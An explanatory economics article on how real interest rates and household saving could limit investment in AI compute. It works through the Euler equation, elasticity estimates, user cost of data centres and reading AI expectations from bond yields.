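# Real interest rates and household saving as limits on AI investment

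## What real interest rates have to do with building AI

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after allowing for inflation. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI companies spend heavily on chips, data centres and power supply (together, *compute investment*) well before most of the revenue comes in. The money to cover that gap ultimately comes from households, which consume less than they earn and supply the savings through banks, pension funds and shareholdings.

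AI may change how willing households are to save. A household that expects AI to make it much richer has less reason to put money aside today. If many households save less for this reason, funds become scarce, the real interest rate rises, and data centres cost more to finance. Widespread confidence in AI could therefore slow the building of AI, at least somewhat. Because real rates are visible in the bond market, outsiders can also use them to guess what investors believe about AI.

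### Nominal and real rates

The nominal interest rate is the rate stated in the loan contract. Suppose someone lends $1,000 for a year at 5%, and both sides expect prices to rise by 2%. If they are right, the lender gets back $1,050 when it takes $1,020 to buy what $1,000 buys now, so the lender's purchasing power grows by about 3%. That 3% is the real interest rate, which is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. The definition uses expected inflation because the borrower and lender agree on the rate before they know how much prices will rise.

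Holders of ordinary bonds face that uncertainty, but inflation-protected bonds remove most of it. The American version is the Treasury Inflation-Protected Security, or TIPS. According to TreasuryDirect's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the principal moves with the consumer price index, and the government pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal. After a year of 2% inflation, the principal of a $1,000 bond rises to $1,020, and a 3% rate pays $30.60 a year instead of $30.

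A bond's *real yield* is its yearly real return if held to maturity, and the TIPS yield is the closest thing the United States has to a directly observable real interest rate. On 16 November 2026, the ordinary 10-year Treasury yield was 5.12% and the real one was 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The gap of 2.2 percentage points is only roughly the yearly inflation that investors expected over the decade, because both yields also include some payment for risk.

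### Saving, investment and the price between them

*Saving* is income that people do not consume. *Investment*, in economics, is spending on new things, such as a factory, a house or a rack of chips, that will help produce something later. Buying existing shares from another investor does not count because it creates nothing new.

For the world as a whole, saving and investment must be equal, because an engineer who spends the year on a data centre is not spending it on anything people can consume that year. But savers and builders plan separately, and the real interest rate is the main thing that brings their plans into line. When firms want to invest more than households want to save, they bid against each other for funds and the rate rises. Firms then drop projects that are no longer profitable, and some households save more. The rate stops rising when the two amounts match. Central bankers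 call the rate that keeps saving and investment in balance the *natural rate*, and the Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) defines it this way.

AI can affect both the demand for capital and the supply of savings. In a speech titled *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that firms would need more capital to take advantage of the technology, and that households might save less because they expected higher lifetime earnings. Each effect would push interest rates up (Barr, 2026).

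The two effects have very different implications for compute, though. The rate rises in both cases, but total investment tends to rise if firms want more funds and falls if households save less. We can't tell from a higher rate alone which has happened.

### A household that expects its income to triple

Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year and expects to earn $180,000, in today's money, ten years from now. If it saves $6,000 at a real interest rate of 3%, it will have about $8,060 in ten years. Few people would want to cut their spending by a tenth in a year when they are relatively poor in order to raise it by about 4.5% in a year when they are rich.

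Borrowing looks much better, because a $6,000 loan on the same terms would let the household spend a tenth more now and repay the debt later with 4.5% of a much larger income. People prefer a steady standard of living to one that is low now and high later, a motive economists call *consumption smoothing*.

One simple benchmark for the rate that would make this household save is the rate at which giving up a tenth of its spending now would add a tenth to its spending later. The $6,000 would have to grow to $18,000, which takes a real return of 11.6% a year, the same as the growth rate of the household's income. Real people may demand more or accept less, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. The Euler equation makes this exact by linking the real rate to impatience, expected consumption growth and risk.

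A household that expects its income to triple can borrow from a neighbour to spend some of that money now, but if every household in the world expects the same, nobody is left to lend and the extra goods don't exist yet. So the real interest rate rises until people give up trying to spend the money early.

The Chicago Fed built a small model that isolates this mechanism. Its households can lend to one another, but the economy has no machines or buildings, so total saving must be zero and only the interest rate can adjust to keep it there. When everyone correctly expects productivity to grow one percentage point a year faster for ten years, the nominal interest rate rises by about half a percentage point. Inflation falls, so the real rate rises by more than that. In another simulation, the same ten years of faster growth come as a series of surprises, with households expecting a return to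 normal each time. The natural rate does not move, because households that don't expect the growth have no reason to spend early.

Christopher Waller, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that in practice people's spending responds rather little to expected wealth, and that many people cannot borrow against future income. In reply, Chicago Fed economists added households that cannot borrow to the model, at about a third of the population, and found that the conclusion held because the people who can save still determine the rate. This answers the point about borrowing well, but it is a weaker answer to the first point, because a simulation can't show that the other two-thirds really do plan ten years ahead.

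### From the household to the data centre

Real yields are a benchmark for what companies pay to borrow (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). A technology company that issues bonds pays roughly what the government pays, plus a margin for the risk of lending to a company. A company that uses its profits instead gives up the interest it could have earned on that cash at the going rate.

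A higher real interest rate raises the yearly cost of holding an asset by a smaller percentage if the asset loses value quickly. If a $10 billion data centre, mostly chips, loses a fifth of its value every year and investors require a real return of 5%, holding it costs $2.5 billion a year, made up of $2 billion of lost value and $500 million of return. Economists call this total the *user cost*. If the required return rises to 8%, the user cost rises 12% to $2.8 billion. For $10 billion worth of flats that lose 2% of their value a year, the same change raises the user cost 43%, from $700 million to $1 billion.

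These round numbers are made up, but the difference they illustrate is real. Chips go out of date so fast that interest is a fairly small part of their cost, whereas it is most of the cost of a long-lived asset. The longer chips actually last, the more the interest rate matters to their owner. Barr notes that firms have traditionally written off computer chips over three years and that some now spread the cost of AI chips over five or more.

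When real rates rise, investment in housing and other long-lived projects is therefore likely to fall before investment in data centres does. This is *crowding out*: some investment falls because higher interest rates have made it unprofitable. It may already be happening in the United States. Capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres was $200 billion in 2024 and is on course to approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), while total private investment is only about $5.5 trillion. Yet private investment as a share of the economy has been roughly flat since 2018, partly because the share going into housing has been falling. AI's effect on interest rates would not explain all of that fall. The article also points to interest rates that are high because of the fight against inflation, and to data-centre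 construction driving up the price of building inputs, which would hurt housebuilders at any interest rate.

More of the money for AI now comes from the bond market. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds from January to mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, says that money going into AI companies' bonds does not go into Treasuries, so the government has to offer higher yields to find buyers. This is the reverse of the traditional worry about crowding out, which was that government borrowing would leave too little money for companies.

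While compute is a modest part of total investment, it can grow by displacing other investment, such as flats and offices. Once it is a large part, further growth has to come mainly from people consuming less, and households that expect to be rich soon are the least willing to do that.

### Modelling how fast compute can grow

This effect matters for growth models of AI, which must project how much the world will spend on compute each year. Two popular shortcuts for projecting that spending leave out households.

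One shortcut is to assume that AI companies can raise any amount at a fixed interest rate, say 4%, and will build data centres until the last one earns just that. This is reasonable for a single company, whose borrowing barely moves the market, but not for an industry trying to raise a tenth of the world's income. Fixing the rate makes the supply of funds in effect unlimited, so only things like chip production or falling returns can hold investment back.

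The other shortcut is to fix the saving rate, so that households save perhaps a quarter of their income whatever they expect to earn later. This does cap total investment, but the household in the example above would keep saving a quarter of its income even if it expected that income to triple, whatever the interest rate. Worse, if AI does raise incomes, the funds available for compute in such a model grow each year, just when consumption smoothing would lead people to save less.

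To capture the effect, a modeller needs households that look ahead and an interest rate that is free to move. In a *general equilibrium* model, interest rates adjust until saving equals investment, instead of being assumed. Some AI growth models treat saving as a choice without centring on a bond market. In *GATE*, which the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025, a central planner decides how much to invest in compute so as to maximise the lifetime wellbeing of a typical household, weighing every extra chip against consumption today. Because the planner looks ahead, it has a reason to consume more now, but it can also see how much there is to gain from building early. The second consideration is strong enough in this model that investment in compute can exceed 10% of world GDP, with most of the spending coming before the payoff.

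### Reading expectations from bond yields

Growth modellers assume what people expect and use the link to work out the interest rate and the amount of compute. Forecasters can use it in reverse, starting from the market interest rate and working back to what people must expect. If investors thought that AI was about to make everyone much richer, they would want to save less and real yields would be high. Low yields may therefore mean that investors don't expect this.

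The argument applies to disaster as well as abundance. People who expect humanity to die out soon have little reason to save either, because nobody will be around to spend the money. From here on, *transformative AI* therefore means AI that greatly raises economic growth or threatens human survival. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who made the best-known version of the argument, use the term more broadly, for AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They too expect it to bring either faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

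The two uses can go wrong in different ways. A growth modeller needs to know how strongly saving responds to expected income and to the interest rate, and how much capital AI can absorb. Someone who infers a forecast from bond yields can ignore data centres almost entirely, but has to rule out the many other things that affect yields, such as government deficits and an ageing population. Even then, they learn only what investors believe about AI, which can be wrong.

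The date of the market evidence also matters, because real yields have risen since. *AGI and the EMH* made the market argument in January 2023, when the 10-year real yield averaged 1.29%, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED database (*Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2025). By October 2026 the yield had reached 2.78% in the same series. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) call this decade's rise in real rates a puzzle.

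## Describing how a household saves when it expects fast growth

The *Euler equation*, on which growth modellers and readers of bond yields both rely, follows from one small decision about saving.

### From a single decision to a formula

If a household gives up one unit of consumption this year to save it, it gets 1 + r units next year, where r is the real interest rate. Economists call the value of one extra unit *marginal utility*, write it u′(c), and assume that it falls as consumption c rises. They also assume that the household cares a little less about next year than about this one, so it discounts next year at a rate ρ, which measures its impatience.

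If the 1 + r units next year are worth more to the household than the unit it gives up, it should save more. As it does so, its consumption falls this year and rises next year, which narrows the gap. The household has no reason to change its plan once

u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ)

where c₀ is consumption this year and c₁ consumption next year. The left side is the cost of saving one more unit, and the right side is what the household gains from it. This is the Euler equation in its simplest form.

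To get numbers out of it, we need to know how quickly marginal utility falls. The usual assumption is that a 1% rise in consumption lowers it by about θ%, where θ is the *smoothing parameter*. With θ = 1, a household that doubles its consumption values an extra dollar half as much as before, and with θ = 2 a quarter as much. Writing g for the growth rate of consumption, the equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ, or roughly r ≈ ρ + θg

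The household in the earlier example, whose income triples in ten years, needed a return of 11.6% a year before it would save. That figure assumes θ = 1 and no impatience. With θ = 2 it would need 24.6%.

The short version is exact only if both rates compound continuously. The difference is negligible at 2% growth, but with θ = 2 and growth of 30% a year, the short version gives 61% and the full version gives 71%. A model with yearly time steps should therefore use the full version.

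A single household takes the real interest rate r as given and chooses how fast its consumption grows. Each extra percentage point of interest raises its preferred growth rate by 1/θ percentage points, so 1/θ is called the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*. For the world as a whole, most of the adjustment has to come from r, because households cannot all consume future goods early.

### Adding extinction and uncertainty

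Suppose humanity dies out with probability δ each year. A saver then collects only with probability 1 − δ and wants a higher return to compensate, so r ≈ ρ + δ + θg. The risk has the same effect as extra impatience. With ρ = 1%, the real interest rate is as follows.

| | 2% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 3% | 11% | 31% |
| θ = 2 | 5% | 21% | 61% |
| θ = 1, with a 1% yearly extinction risk | 4% | 12% | 32% |

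The 31% is the benchmark of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, who take growth above 30% a year as the mark of transformative AI that goes well. (Their paper writes the elasticity, 1/θ, as σ, and the δ in its Euler equation is the chance of survival, although the text introduces it as the chance of death.)

A 1% yearly risk of extinction, which amounts to almost 10% over a decade, raises the interest rate only as much as one extra percentage point of growth would at θ = 1. At θ = 2, it takes two points of risk to match one point of growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) use this ratio in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* to interpret a small fall in bond yields. With θ = 2, the fall could reflect a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected growth or a drop of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme event. Their extreme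 events include a world so abundant that extra consumption is worth nothing to anyone, which would make saving as pointless as extinction would.

Fear of a disaster that people would survive has the opposite effect. It makes safe bonds more attractive, because they would still pay out when people badly needed the money, and this lowers the interest rate. Uncertainty about growth in general also lowers the rate through *precautionary saving*, because a household that might end up poor has a reason to save even if it will probably be rich.

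A household's desire to save in case things go badly can outweigh the effect of higher expected growth. Take a household with θ = 2 and ρ = 1% that is certain of 2% growth. It is content with its plan at a real rate of 5.1%. Now suppose AI gives it an even chance of consuming 40% more next year or 20% less. Its expected growth rises to 10%, but the rate falls to about −2.5%, because an extra dollar is worth three times as much to it in the bad outcome as in the good one. With θ = 1, the rate falls only from 3.0% to 2.8%.

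If growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if its logarithm does), the formula becomes

r ≈ ρ + δ + θg − ½θ² × variance of growth

The last term is small for a whole country in normal times. American consumption growth has typically differed from its average by about 3.5 percentage points, which at θ = 2 lowers the interest rate by only a quarter of a point. The term becomes important when people think AI could either enrich or ruin them.

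### Why a higher return can reduce saving

A higher interest rate can lead a household to save more or less. Each dollar saved buys more later, which encourages saving (the *substitution effect*). But the household also needs to save less to reach any given future standard of living, so it can afford to spend more now (the *income effect*). The value of θ determines which effect is larger.

Suppose a household has $100,000 to spend over two periods, has no other income, and values both periods equally. If savings earn nothing, it saves half. If savings double in value between the periods, a household with θ = 1 still saves $50,000, because the income and substitution effects cancel. With θ = 2 it saves about $41,000, and with θ = 0.5 about $67,000. Whether a higher return raises or lowers saving therefore depends on whether the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/θ, is above or below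 one. Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2023) propose ways to estimate this, as well as the elasticity's exact value.

If a household is borrowing against the income it expects from AI, higher rates make it poorer, so the income and substitution effects both push it to spend less now, whatever its θ. In a model with both young workers and retired investors, a rise in rates can therefore lead the workers to cut their spending while the investors increase theirs.

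Norwegian tax data suggest that the income effect can be very strong. In 2010 the tax authorities began to value homes with a statistical model that treated neighbouring areas as separate blocks, so owners of similar houses on either side of a boundary could get very different wealth-tax bills. The tax takes about 1% a year of wealth above a threshold, which lowers the return on saving. Ring (2024), in *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, compared households near these boundaries and found that those with higher bills saved more. For each extra krone of tax, their yearly net financial saving rose by 3.76 kroner, mostly because they earned more, for instance by retiring later. Ring's model of lifetime saving reproduces this result only with an elasticity between 0.06 and 0.12, or a θ of roughly 8 to 17. An elasticity above 0.5 gives responses outside the statistical margin of error. But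 the average household in the sample was close to retirement, and people with thirty years of work ahead of them may react differently.

### How large is θ?

Ring's estimate of the elasticity is near the bottom of a wide range. Havranek (2013) collected 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and found that researchers reported negative and insignificant results less often than they should, which raised the average elasticity by about 0.5. After correcting for this, Havranek puts the average at zero in studies of whole economies and at 0.3 to 0.4 in household-level studies of asset owners. Elasticities above 0.8 do not fit most of the evidence, which would rule out θ = 1, the value behind the 31% benchmark.

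Other researchers estimate θ from particular choices that people make. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2020) uses the jumps in British mortgage rates when a loan passes certain fractions of the house's value. Borrowers who put in a little more cash now pay less interest later, and the number who do so is some evidence of how willing people are to postpone consumption. *The Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (Engelhardt and Kumar, 2008) studies American households that can join 401(k) retirement plans. *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) fits a model of lifetime saving to Swedish wealth and income records. *Limited Asset Market Participation and the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (Vissing-Jorgensen) separates American households by which assets they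 hold.

Estimates can also be based on what people tell surveys they expect, rather than on how they behave. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2015) do this for the United States, and Marencak and Nghiem (2024) do it for Europe in *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution in the Euro Area*. The last column below shows the real interest rate that each estimate implies at 2% growth, with ρ = 1% and no risk.

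| Study | People studied | Elasticity | θ | Implied real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Norwegian homeowners | 0.06–0.12 | 8–17 | 18–34% |
| Best and colleagues | UK mortgage borrowers | 0.1 | 10 | 21% |
| Havranek | Asset holders, many studies | 0.3–0.4 | 2.5–3.3 | 6–8% |
| Vissing-Jorgensen | US stockholders | 0.3–0.4 | 2.5–3.3 | 6–8% |
| Crump and colleagues | US survey respondents | 0.5 | 2 | 5% |
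| Calvet and colleagues | Swedish investors (median) | 0.70 | 1.4 | 3.9% |
| Engelhardt and Kumar | US households with 401(k) access | 0.74 | 1.4 | 3.7% |
| Marencak and Nghiem | Euro-area survey respondents | 0.7–0.8 | 1.25–1.4 | 3.5–3.9% |
| Vissing-Jorgensen | US bondholders | 0.8–1 | 1–1.25 | 3–3.5% |

For questions about bond yields and the funding of data centres, estimates for people who own financial assets probably deserve the most weight. Most of these put θ between 1 and 3, which at 30% growth still allows real rates from 31% to 91%. Individual studies are also imprecise. Engelhardt and Kumar's 95% interval for the elasticity runs from 0.37 to 1.21. Among the Swedish households, the mean elasticity is 2.01, nearly three times the median, because a minority seem willing to shift a great deal of consumption between years.

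Households may not follow the Euler equation at all. Crawley and Gamber (2025, revised June 2026), in *Household Consumption Does Not Respond Directly to Interest Rates*, examined how American spending, incomes and interest rates moved after ten kinds of economic shock, including changes in monetary policy, military spending, taxes and technology. Their model assumed θ = 1 and let households be slow to notice news. It fitted best when households never updated their beliefs about interest rates and about 30% of them updated their beliefs about future income each quarter. On this account, when the central bank raises rates, people spend less because they earn less, and the better return on saving has no effect.

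This evidence covers only the few years after each shock, and people might well notice a real rate of 10% that lasted for a decade. If they did not, they would still spend more on hearing that they were going to be rich, and higher rates would not persuade them to save more. Investment, including investment in AI, would then have to be cut back to match what households saved.

### Impatience and attitudes to risk

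The discount rate ρ matters less than θ for most questions about AI, because changing it shifts every rate in the first table by the same amount and doesn't alter the effect of growth. Estimates of ρ vary even more than estimates of θ. Calvet and colleagues find a median of 4.08% a year, while Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, in *Individual Discount Rates*, find an average of 33% from laboratory and field experiments after correcting for publication bias. If ρ were 33%, real interest rates would be above 30% even in an economy that did not grow, so the experiments must be measuring something besides impatience, such as a shortage of cash or doubts about being paid.

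A practical alternative is to choose the ρ that reproduces today's interest rate, such as EconoTimes' figure of 2.92% for mid-November 2026. If people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, θ = 1 requires a ρ of 0.9%, which is reasonable. But θ = 2 requires −1.1%, which would mean people care more about next year than about this one. Either θ is lower than 2 or the formula leaves out something that holds interest rates down.

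Risk is an obvious candidate, but the simple formula handles it badly because θ measures both how much a household dislikes having little now and plenty later and how much it dislikes gambling. These attitudes can differ, since someone may be willing to live frugally for twenty years but still refuse to bet their savings.

*Epstein–Zin preferences*, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in the 1980s and Philippe Weil arrived at independently, give each attitude its own parameter. The household first works out what guaranteed standard of living it would accept in place of its uncertain future, using a risk-aversion parameter γ. It then weighs that guaranteed amount against consumption today, using θ. If growth follows the same bell curve every year and one year's luck tells you nothing about the next, the interest rate is

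r ≈ ρ + θg − ½[γ(1 + θ) − θ] × variance of growth

Setting γ = θ gives the earlier formula without extinction risk. Even when the two differ, expected growth is multiplied by θ alone, and risk aversion affects only precautionary saving. Chow and colleagues note that Flynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion about growth for this type of preferences, and that the effect of extinction risk is also unchanged.

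The Swedish data are a good reason to use two parameters. Households there have a risk aversion of about 7.5 and a median θ of only 1.4, and risk aversion is almost uncorrelated with the elasticity (−0.09). With these values, ρ = 1%, growth of 2% and the historical variability of American consumption, the formula gives a real rate of about 2.9%. Using 7.5 for both parameters would give about 13%. The 2.9% is very close to the actual yield in November 2026, but this is partly luck, since using the Swedish households' own median discount rate would raise it to 6%.

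### How well the equation fits ordinary data

Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, applied these preferences to American data from 1889 to 1978. Over that period, consumption grew by about 1.8% a year, safe assets returned 0.75% a year after inflation, and shares returned 6.2 percentage points more than safe assets. With an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk aversion of 1, Weil's model produces a safe rate of 20% to 25%. It is hard to see why people so reluctant to have less now and more later would lend at 0.75% while getting steadily richer. Weil named this the *risk-free rate puzzle*.

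Lowering θ to 1 brings the model's safe rate down to around 4%, which is still several times too high. Weil could match both the safe rate and the *equity premium* (the extra return on shares), but only by setting risk aversion to about 45, when the usual estimates are between 1 and 5. Weil thought it more likely that people are eager for safe savings because they face far more risk than national averages show and cannot insure against it.

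The puzzle is about the level of interest rates. The equation can still be right about how much rates will change if whatever holds them down stays the same when AI arrives. It is therefore safer to use the equation for changes, starting from today's yield and adding θ times the change in expected growth. Even this method fails if AI makes people's incomes riskier.

Past changes in growth also give the equation only weak support. Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, collected interest rates and prices for 17 countries, with some data going back to 1800. Higher average growth went with higher average real rates in some samples, but the link was modest at best and depended on which countries and years they included. They concluded that financial regulation, inflation trends and asset bubbles had often obscured the link. Andrews and Farboodi list several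 other studies with modest or negative results.

Chow and colleagues argue that much of this work measured real rates poorly. A typical study subtracts an inflation forecast based only on past inflation from the nominal rate. In September 2023, such a forecast for the United States would have been about 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the estimated real rate would have been about one percentage point too low. Old government bonds also carried a risk of default. Over a few years, causation tends to run from rates to growth, because central banks slow the economy when they raise rates. But Chow and colleagues find a positive link between growth and real rates when they use inflation-protected bonds and horizons of ten years or more.

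Another, simpler reason to expect weak results is that long-run growth in rich countries has mostly varied by only a couple of percentage points. With θ = 1, this should have moved real rates by about the same amount, and wars and bouts of inflation have moved them by much more. The effect of 10% growth would be far easier to see. The old studies are therefore weak evidence against the equation, but they show that a change of one or two points in yields could have many causes besides expected growth.

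### Using the wrong growth rate, or stretching θ too far

In the formula, g is the growth of consumption per person. GDP forecasts are easy to find, but GDP and consumption can grow at very different rates in an investment boom. Suppose GDP grows by 10% in a year with a constant population, while data centres raise investment's share of GDP from 25% to 30%. Consumption then grows by only 2.7%. With θ = 2 and ρ = 1%, this gives a real rate of about 6% for that year, whereas using GDP growth would give 21%. The gap in growth rates can't last, because investment's share of GDP can't keep rising forever, so longer-term rates should reflect the later catch-up in consumption.

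The relevant consumption is also that of the people who hold the asset. The expectations of someone with no savings and no access to credit don't affect the bond market, which is why Vissing-Jorgensen estimates the elasticity separately for asset holders. If AI's gains go mainly to people who don't set the price of safe bonds, fast growth might not raise yields at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model with unequal households in which the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. National consumption figures can mislead for the same reason, so Chow and colleagues run their tests with both GDP and consumption, as GDP may track investors' spending more closely.

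A subtler mistake is to apply a θ estimated at normal growth rates to 30% growth. After ten years of 2% growth, people consume 22% more than at the start, but after ten years of 30% growth they consume nearly 14 times as much. With θ = 2, an extra dollar is then worth 1/190 of what it was worth before. No study in the table includes people who went through a change like that.

θ may not stay constant when consumption grows this much. Crossley and Low show in *Is the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Constant?* that it cannot be the same for rich and poor, given how differently they divide their budgets between goods. Havranek, Horvath and colleagues (2015) compared estimates across countries and found larger elasticities in rich countries and among asset holders. This suggests that θ falls as people get richer, and that 61% is too high if θ is 2 today. Extra consumption would also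 stay more valuable if there were new products worth buying, or if people compared themselves with neighbours who had become equally rich. On the other hand, people who already had everything they wanted would have little reason to save for more, and then even 61% might be too low.

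## Letting household saving limit compute investment

The Euler equation gives an interest rate once we know how fast consumption will grow. In a model of AI, growth depends on how many data centres firms build, which depends on the interest rate and on how much households save. A modeller therefore has to solve for growth, investment, saving and the interest rate together.

### Closing the model

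A firm keeps buying compute until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its user cost:

marginal product of compute = required return + depreciation

The *marginal product* is the extra output per year from one more dollar of capital. It usually falls as firms buy more, because they use the first chips for the most valuable work. The required return is the real interest rate plus a premium for risk.

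Wachter and Wachter (2026) apply this condition to American technology companies in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They assume a required real return of 15% on AI capital and depreciation of 25% a year, so the last dollar invested has to bring in 40 cents a year. For the rest of the economy's capital, which is less risky and lasts longer, they assume a required return of 5% and depreciation of 7%, which add up to 12 cents a year.

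Firms that build houses, factories and power lines follow the same rule, so at any given interest rate we can work out how much investment firms want in total. On the other side is the household. The Euler equation determines how fast its consumption grows, and its lifetime budget determines the level from which consumption starts. In a closed economy (one that can't borrow from abroad), what it doesn't consume has to cover all investment:

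output − consumption = investment in compute + investment in everything else

This last condition closes the model, because the interest rate has to make it hold. To solve the model, a modeller guesses a path for the interest rate, works out what firms and households would do, and corrects the guess until the two sides of the condition match in every year. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) solves its model of automation in much the same way, but starts from guessed amounts of capital and software.

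### When growth arrives by itself

The Chicago Fed's model without machines or buildings assumes that AI will make households richer whether or not they invest. Once households can also invest, part of the adjustment happens through investment instead of the interest rate.

Suppose a household has 100 units of goods now and will receive another 50 in twenty years. If it invests I units today, it gets back 20√I units in twenty years, so the first units it invests earn the most. With θ = 1 and no impatience, it invests 25 units. It then consumes 75 now and 150 later, and the last unit it invests doubles in value over the twenty years, a return of 3.5% a year.

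Now the household learns that AI will raise its later income from 50 units to 200. It cuts its investment from 25 units to 11 and consumes the difference. It drops the least productive projects, so the last unit it still invests triples in value, a return of 5.6% a year. Investment falls by more than half only because the household expects to be rich. AI hasn't arrived yet, and every project would return the same amount as before.

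This example makes the extreme assumption that AI doesn't change what the projects pay. If AI also quadrupled what every project pays, the household would invest 25 units, just as it did before the news, and the return would rise to 11% a year. Investment is unchanged only when θ = 1; the news would still reduce it if θ were higher and would increase it if θ were lower. Since most estimates for people who own financial assets put θ above 1, smoothing probably holds back investment even when AI makes investment more productive.

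In a model with many years and a large existing stock of capital, the short-term interest rate takes time to respond. It depends on what today's capital earns, so it rises only as years of low investment make capital scarcer. Long-term yields rise immediately because they reflect the higher short-term rates to come.

### When growth has to be bought

The result is very different if AI makes people rich only after they have paid for the machines. In today's economy, extra machines earn less and less because there aren't enough workers to use them. If AI and robots could do every job, doubling the number of machines would double output. Economists call this an *AK* economy because output is a constant, *A*, times capital, *K*.

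Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note* describes a takeoff driven by this feedback and gives the example of an economy that needs two dollars of machines to produce one dollar of output a year. If those machines lose 20% of their value each year, the return net of depreciation is 50% − 20% = 30%.

The return stays at 30% however many machines there are. At any lower interest rate firms would want to build without limit, and at any higher one they would build nothing. Technology therefore fixes r, and the Euler equation gives the growth rate instead:

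growth = (r − ρ) / θ

With r = 30% and ρ = 1%, the results are as follows.

| θ | Growth per year | Time to double | Share of net output saved | Share of gross output saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 2.4 years | 97% | 98% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 4.8 years | 48% | 69% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 7.2 years | 32% | 59% |

The saving rates follow from simple accounting. Every dollar of machines produces 30 cents a year after depreciation. To make the stock of machines grow by 14.5%, households must save 14.5 of those 30 cents, or 48%. Measured before depreciation, the same household saves 34.5 cents out of 50, because it also has to replace the machines that wear out. Published figures for national saving and investment are often gross, so it's easy to compare the wrong ones. (The growth rates assume continuous compounding. A model with yearly steps gives 28.7%, 13.5% and 8.8%.)

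The interest rate is 30% in every row of the table. A household that cares more about smoothing its consumption saves less, so the economy grows more slowly, but the rate doesn't change. When growth didn't depend on saving, the same preference raised the rate. The Euler equation holds in both cases, but the modeller should take the return as given if growth depends on saving and take growth as given if it doesn't.

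Mixing up the two leads to bad forecasts. Someone who expects 30% growth and believes θ is 2 will calculate an interest rate of 61%. But if machines earn only 30%, no firm can pay 61%, and households with θ = 2 won't save enough for the economy to grow at 30%. The consistent forecast is growth of 14.5% and an interest rate of 30%.

Growth in this case is extremely sensitive to θ. With Ring's estimates of 8 to 17 from the Norwegian wealth tax, a return of 30% would produce growth of only about 2% to 4% a year. If θ were 1, households would consume only 3% of net output, which is hard to imagine anyone choosing. Below about 0.97, the formula breaks down because households would have to save more than they produce.

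The AK economy is also a limiting case. Coefficient Giving notes that the size of the takeoff depends on investment behaviour, depreciation, and whether land, energy or materials run short. If any of these inputs runs short, each new machine earns less than the one before, the return falls below 30%, and growth falls too.

Saving may not be the scarcest input at first, either. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simulates 71 sectors of the American economy after full automation, using energy production as a stand-in for the size of the economy. If all equipment runs around the clock and new capital takes no time to build, energy production doubles in 3.8 years when people save 30% of GDP and in 2.6 years when they save 50%. Saving more than about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machinery and other capital goods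 can't expand any faster. Consumption smoothing slows growth in this simulation only if it keeps saving below that level.

### Which investment gives way first

For now, most of the economy lies between these two cases, and interest rates can rise while firms are still choosing between many kinds of capital. Assets that depreciate quickly are less sensitive to the interest rate, as the earlier comparison of a data centre with a block of flats showed, and a larger rise in rates makes the difference very clear.

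If the required return rises from 3% to 10%, the user cost of chips that lose 30% of their value a year rises from 33% to 40% of their price, an increase of 21%. The user cost of buildings that lose 3% a year rises from 6% to 13%, an increase of 117%.

In the production function that Wachter and Wachter use, where capital receives a third of income, the amount of capital firms want is proportional to the user cost raised to the power −1.5. If nothing else changed, these increases in user cost would lead firms to want 25% fewer chips and 69% fewer buildings.

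A depreciation rate of 30% corresponds to a life of a little over three years, close to the traditional accounting life that Barr mentions. But Microsoft and Alphabet now write off their servers over six years, according to Wachter and Wachter. Amazon also used six years, but in 2025 it cut the life of some servers to five because AI technology was moving so fast. The 3% rate for buildings is lower than any rate in the paper, which uses 5% for data-centre buildings and their power supply. The table shows how much the user cost rises at different rates.

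| Asset | Depreciation per year | User cost at a 3% return | User cost at a 10% return | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (example above) | 30% | 33% | 40% | 21% |
| AI capital (Wachter and Wachter's main assumption) | 25% | 28% | 35% | 25% |
| Computing equipment with a five-year life | 20% | 23% | 30% | 30% |
| Whole data centre, two-thirds equipment by cost | 15% | 18% | 25% | 39% |
| Capital outside AI | 7% | 10% | 17% | 70% |
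| Data-centre buildings and power supply | 5% | 8% | 15% | 88% |
| Buildings (example above) | 3% | 6% | 13% | 117% |

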